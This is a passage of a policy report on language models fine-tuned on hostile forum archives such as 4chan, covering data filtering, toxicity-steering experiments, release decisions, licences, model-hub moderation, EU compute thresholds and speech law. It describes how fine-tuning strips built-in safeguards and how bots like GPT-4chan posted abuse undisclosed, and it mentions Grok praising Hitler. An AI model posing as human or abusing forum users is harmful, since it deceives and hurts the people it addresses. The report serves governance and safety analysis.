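Dangerous technical advice requires particular facts, which come from relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering pretraining data works against such advice, and that filtering won't work for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these didn't consistently resist later fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data.

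Hostility is hard to filter out of training data because it can be expressed in ordinary words. "Ask someone cleverer next time" contains no word that a filter could sensibly remove, and a model that can give helpful answers can already produce every part of the sentence. Rudeness also appeared very early in OLMo 3's pretraining, so a filter would have to be almost perfect to keep the trait out.

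Data for training a hostile model is also easier to get than data for restoring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle to restoring such knowledge, since the research materials behind their own tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Training a hostile model takes only an archive of a hostile forum, which is often free.

Some hostility depends on specific knowledge. An antisemitic board has coded terms and an elaborate mythology that a filter could remove from the pretraining data, but fine-tuning on the board's archive would teach them again. The distinction between knowledge and propensity is still a hypothesis drawn from small models, and nobody has tested a built-in safeguard by fine-tuning on a real community. If the distinction holds, starting from a filtered model could still limit the worst outcome, because a model fine-tuned on an extremist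 board would be just as abusive but would know less about weapons.

### 4chan text in pretraining

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. This second effect would be a drawback for a forum that wanted help with moderation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text from the archive Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The scores below are for prompts about minority groups and run from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

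| Step after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary requests | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before these steps and less toxic after each of them. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity along with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts or fails. With more examples, the model develops a more distinct direction for toxicity, which is easier to find and subtract. With steering, a 10% share of 4chan data gave the best results, and larger shares were less effective. Strong steering made the model noticeably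 worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had very little effect.

The experiment used small models and only two training runs for each mixture, so the best share of hostile text for a modern model could be quite different. It is still good evidence that removing hostile text does not always make a model safer. The approach helps most when a company runs the model itself and can keep the steering switched on.

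Someone who downloads the weights can leave the steering off and use the model that scored 49.5 instead of the steered one that scored 41.4. The effects of training on preferred and rejected answers stay in the weights, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether they survive later fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues' results with harmless requests give reason to doubt that they do.

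## Release policies, hosting rules and law

Nobody has yet shown that a safeguard built into a model's weights can stop it from learning hostility, so other controls have to act on people and companies. The hardest person to reach is a hobbyist who has already downloaded an open-weight model and a forum's archive. The developer of the original model has almost no control over this person. Forums, model hubs, governments and the sites where a bot might post have more, mainly once the hobbyist publishes something.

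### The decision to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released two larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This staged release gave outside researchers time to study the risks and led to the Middlebury Institute's work on extremist texts. But by August two computer science graduates had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to build and publish their own version of the largest model. A month after OpenAI released the largest version, hobbyists launched AI Dungeon, which was built on it.

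In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence about marginal risk. The NTIA considered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so its review did not cover most of the models that hobbyists fine-tune.

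Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training them with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and on hacking contests for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned models were less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. They were perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

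This is the right kind of test because it measures what other people could turn the model into, but it covered dangerous capabilities and not hostility. Adding a hostile forum archive would probably not have changed the decision. Any capable open-weight model can learn to insult people, so a comparison with existing models would have shown little added risk.

American policy in late 2026 still mostly favours releasing open-weight models. The 2025 AI Action Plan stressed their importance, as the law firm O'Melveny noted. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to protect federal systems and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, by the software vendor Carahsoft, says the order rules out any new mandatory licence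 for releasing a model.

The White House then drew up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models for cybersecurity risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the scheme who said it would not apply to open-weight models. By October the government still hadn't published the scheme, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system whose coverage was unclear.

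Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under which a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. In the same week, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

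Even the strictest of these bills would do little about a forum model. It could keep a future advanced model off the internet, but the models in the documented cases have between 6 and 70 billion parameters, and people already have copies. Meta can't switch off Llama 3.1 because it has released the weights. A company that keeps the weights can switch off its model, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives an example. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

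### Licences

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it releases. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids using the model, or a fine-tuned version, to harass or bully people, and forbids presenting the output as human writing. An operator who secretly ran a hostile bot on Llama would break both rules.

Many other models have no such rules. GPT-J, Mistral Small, gpt-oss and most of the Qwen models that hobbyists use come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people do with a model's output. Google's older Gemma models had a list of prohibited uses, but Gemma 4 is also under Apache 2.0. Kilcher's GPT-4chan, Yotsuba, the larger GPT4chan and Assistant_Pepe 32B all started from models with this licence, so it set no conduct rules for their makers.

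No public record shows a developer enforcing rules like Meta's against a hobbyist's fine-tuned model. Meta sent copyright notices about leaked copies of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but it was protecting its own weights. It seems lax about enforcing even conditions that are easy to check. The Llama 3.1 licence requires the name of any published fine-tuned version to begin with "Llama", but the names GPT4chan 8B and Assistant_Pepe 8B do not begin with it.

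To enforce its licence terms, a developer would have to find the fine-tuned model, identify its maker and prove the misuse. It could then end the licence and demand that the maker delete the weights, but it couldn't check a private computer for copies. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights, since a program calculates them. If copyright doesn't apply, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to it.

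The person who fine-tunes a model can add conditions too. frzr-labs released Yotsuba under an OpenRAIL licence, a type that permits free use except for listed purposes. The licence bans showing people the output without their consent, including in public posts made by hand or with a bot, and places a similar ban on passing on the weights. These terms prohibit what Kilcher's bots did but do not restrict private experiments. To enforce them, however, a small developer would have to discover the breach and pay for lawyers.

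European law gives publishers a slight reason to avoid such conditions. A model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, but a research-only licence doesn't qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Proportionate restrictions on high-risk uses are allowed, though it's unclear whether a ban on rude posts would count as such a restriction.

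### Forums' control over their text

Large platforms have made it harder to copy their posts in bulk. Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data in 2023 and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academic studies had relied on. It has also sued companies over scraping, including Anthropic in 2025. Discord forbids developers from training language models on messages collected through its API, and in 2025 X banned the use of its posts to train foundation models. 4chan, by contrast, offers a public API for reading its threads, and the archive that Kilcher used has been available to download since 2020.

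These limits matter much more to a company that wants billions of posts than to a hobbyist, who may need only 1,000 examples. If a typical thread yields 20 pairs of post and reply, 50 threads are enough, and a member could save those by hand in an hour without triggering any limit on automated access. A platform also cannot recall archives that people copied before it changed its rules. Academic researchers have lost more than hobbyists, because they need large samples and usually have to follow the terms.

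Fan fiction writers have a stronger legal position than most forum members because they hold the copyright in long original texts. In spring 2025 someone uploaded a dataset of about 12.6 million works from Archive of Our Own to Hugging Face. The non-profit that runs the archive sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. The uploader contested the notice and posted copies on other sites. The takedown made the dataset harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded it could still train on it.

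It is less clear whether a copyright owner could have a trained model removed. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. A London court ruled the same month that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. If other courts follow both rulings, a model that repeats posts word for word will be easier to challenge than one that has learned only a forum's writing style. A hobbyist who trains for ten passes over the posts would then run a greater legal risk than one who trains for two, because repeated passes make memorisation more likely.

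How privacy law applies also depends on whether the weights are published. The EU's data protection rules exempt purely personal or household activity, which probably covers a bot that six friends train on their own chat, but wouldn't cover someone who releases the weights publicly. If the maker of the bicycle forum model published it, Odile could demand that the maker remove her personal data, but there is no reliable way to remove one person's posts from a finished model. The maker would probably have to delete the weights and train again without her posts.

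### Model hubs

Hugging Face is the only company whose rules cover most published fine-tuned models. Its rules restrict content that promotes hate speech or discrimination or involves harassment, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a policy-tracking site. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse, and the company can remove content and suspend accounts. It can also act case by case on a model that fits none of the listed categories. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company says it built the rules around consent, both to what people see and to how their identities and expressions are represented. Members of a forum could plausibly object that a model that generates text in their name represents them without their consent.

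Rules about hate speech are hard to apply to model weights, because a moderator has to run the model to see any insults. GitHub, which hosts code, handles a similar difficulty in its policy on AI tools by considering context, including how the maker configured and marketed a project, what the documentation contains and which sites it links to. This works well against someone who advertises a model as a harassment tool, but a maker who describes the same model in dull academic language would probably escape enforcement.

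Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. (Tech Against Terrorism's figure of more than 29,000 covers repositories that advertise such models, probably a looser definition.) In October the company took down one model whose name described it as altered for offensive hacking, but it left up several others by the same uploader and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

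The removed model had an obvious purpose. The maker of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine", and such a model has many harmless uses. But Hugging Face has also missed clear violations. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic images of celebrities, which the rules forbid. A hostile forum model is a much less clear case than either, so Hugging Face will probably contact its maker only if journalists or researchers complain first, as they did about GPT-4chan.

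Gating a model is milder than removing it. Hugging Face lets an author either open the download to anyone who fills in a form or approve each request by hand. The form records a name and an email address, which might discourage a prankster but not someone with a spare account. frzr-labs chose manual approval for Yotsuba. Curious visitors to their public website can read the model's output without getting the weights, and frzr-labs can limit the number of requests or shut the site down. This arrangement makes it difficult to produce a flood of posts.

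When a hub removes a model, copies remain elsewhere, as happened with GPT-4chan. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on who looks for those copies. Suppose 1,000 people would download a hostile model from the hub, and 50 of them intend to abuse it. If 30 of those 50 find a copy elsewhere after the hub removes it, but only 95 of the other 950 do, removal stops 20 people who intended abuse and 855 who didn't.

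| | Model on the hub | Model removed |
|---|---|---|
| People who intend abuse | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

In this invented example, removal cuts downloads by 87.5% but the number of abusers by only 40%. The real pattern is probably similar, because people with a purpose search harder. Removal still stops 20 less determined abusers and keeps the model away from hundreds of curious people, some of whom would have connected it to a group chat without thinking. Researchers lose the most, because they may have good reasons to want the model but can't cite or rely on an unofficial copy.

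Adapters make removal even less effective. The adapter in Dettmers and colleagues' example was 26 MB, small enough to share in a chat. Anyone with the archive and about $30 could also train a new one.

In September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA says the site hosts more than 3 million models and promises to keep it open to the whole industry. NVIDIA makes most of the graphics cards used for fine-tuning, so it profits when more people train models, but a company of its size has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face did in 2022. NVIDIA has not announced any change to the site's content rules.

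### Sites where bots post

A platform can close an account that posts too much without knowing whether the text comes from GPT-4chan, a stock model or a person. Platform rules are therefore one of the few controls that apply to a hobbyist who runs a model at home and never releases it.

Limits on posting are simple and work well against a flood. If the board had allowed each account one post every ten minutes, Kilcher's nine bots could have written at most 1,296 posts in 24 hours, and he would have needed 105 accounts to reach 15,000 in that time. Such a limit hardly affects most members, though it would annoy the busiest ones during a live event.

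A posting limit would not stop a bot that posts five times a day, which would also be harder to spot than Kilcher's bots were. Checking that an account belongs to a person is more thorough. Reddit announced plans for such checks in May 2025, after the University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview. But these checks threaten anonymity, which members of a support group may need more than protection from bots. A verified person can also paste in a model's output.

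Small forums have fewer staff but know their members better. The moderators of the bicycle forum could hold every newcomer's first three posts for approval. Marrow's question about the squeak would then not appear until the evening, a delay that is justified only if bots are a real problem.

### The EU's threshold for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Hobbyists who fine-tune a model may wonder whether these powers apply to them.

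The Commission answered this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to update the weights takes about four more.

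For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, $C$ is $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold of a third is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes $4.8\times10^{18}$ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. A graphics card that performs 50 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in a little over a day, but would take about 150 years to reach the threshold.

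| Training | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original model | $7.2\times10^{23}$ |
| One third of the original | $2.4\times10^{23}$ |
| One third of $10^{23}$ | $3.3\times10^{22}$ |
| One pass over the whole /pol/ archive | $3.2\times10^{20}$ |
| 100 million tokens of forum text | $4.8\times10^{18}$ |

The third row is the threshold for a modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure. The fourth assumes 50 tokens for each of the archive's 134.5 million posts. Even training on all of those posts would take only about a hundredth of the computation set by the lower threshold. Training an adapter takes about a third less computation than the formula gives, because the program doesn't calculate updates for the fixed weights.

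When the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, and the test is whether someone trains on a third as many tokens as the publisher did. For this model, that means 5 trillion tokens of forum posts. The threshold rises as publishers train on more text, moving it further out of a hobbyist's reach. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations to train, which is below the $10^{23}$ at which the guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. It would therefore probably have been outside these rules even before Kilcher fine-tuned it.

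*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the one-third compute figure is an indicative criterion, so other factors can also make a modification significant. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Teaching a model to sneer at beginners changes its manner but hardly affects any of these.

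According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a hobbyist who did cross the threshold would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. None of these duties would require the model to be civil, though forum members could learn from the summary that somebody had used their posts. Uploading the model to a hub wouldn't make the hub its provider.

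The threshold still applied in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July, mainly delays some duties, simplifies others for smaller organisations and bans more harmful uses, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. None of those changes concerns fine-tuning by individuals. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement. The Commission can revise them without new legislation, but a threshold low enough to cover hobbyists would also cover every small company that adapts a model to answer customers' emails.

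### Duties to disclose bots

The open letter against GPT-4chan objected mainly to posting the model's output without revealing that a bot wrote it. The AI Act now requires providers of systems that talk directly to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Authorities began to enforce the Act's transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

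The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes. The exemption might not protect someone who builds a bot and releases it on a public board, because a person who puts their own system into service also counts as a provider under the Act. That reading is untested. An authority would also have to identify the operator, who may be in another country and using an anonymous account.

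American disclosure duties are narrower. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to sell something or influence a vote, so it doesn't cover a prank on a message board. Neither US federal law nor UK law imposes a general duty to disclose that a bot is artificial.

Disclosing that an account is a bot addresses deception, but it doesn't make the bot less abusive. Everybody on X knew that Grok was a machine when it praised Hitler. A label does let readers ignore or block the account, and it helps moderators know where to look. A group of friends running a bot on their own server loses nothing by labelling it.

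### Hostile speech that is lawful

Much of what a model fine-tuned on a hostile forum writes would be legal if a person had written it, especially in the United States. The table gives the general legal position for public posts and omits many exceptions.

| Post | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting a beginner | Lawful | Usually lawful, but insult is a crime in some countries, including Germany | Usually lawful |
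| Abuse of women as a group | Lawful | Varies by country | Usually lawful unless grossly offensive |
| Holocaust denial | Lawful | A crime in many countries | No specific offence |
| Stirring up hatred of an ethnic group | Lawful unless it is a threat or incites imminent violence | All countries must treat public incitement as a crime | A crime if threatening, abusive or insulting, and intended or likely to stir up hatred |
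| Serious threat to a named person | A crime | A crime | A crime |

The same hostile model could be legal to run in public in Ohio and get its operator prosecuted in Berlin. In the US, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech from government punishment. A US law against publishing hostile models would face the same constitutional obstacle, and publishers would also argue that the weights themselves are protected speech. American courts have accepted that argument for some computer code but haven't settled it for language models.

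Platforms' legal duties vary by jurisdiction. In the EU, hosts must let people report illegal content and must act on valid reports. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal posts. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what users write and lets them remove lawful abuse. A platform's own rules can therefore be much stricter than the law, and they are usually the only rules against ordinary rudeness.

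Criminal liability also depends on what the operator knew. An operator whose bot posts 15,000 messages hasn't read them all and may not have intended any particular one. In the US, a conviction for making threats requires at least recklessness, meaning the speaker ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening. An operator who had tested the model and seen it threaten people would find it hard to deny knowing the risk. Unfortunately, this means an operator who never tests the model may have a better defence than one who does.

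Lawmakers can ban a type of AI tool outright when nearly all its intended uses are illegal. The EU did this in 2026 with tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. A similar ban on hostile forum models would be much harder to write, because the same model can produce an illegal reply, a lawful insult and a good answer about bicycle parts. Training or owning such a model is not in itself an offence in any of the three jurisdictions.

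Harassment law fits some of the harm better, because it covers repeated conduct regardless of the tool. In England, two incidents aimed at the same person can be enough. The law would cover an operator whose bot insults one member of a support group every day, but it fits poorly when a bot insults 4,000 strangers once each, although the total number of insults may be far higher.
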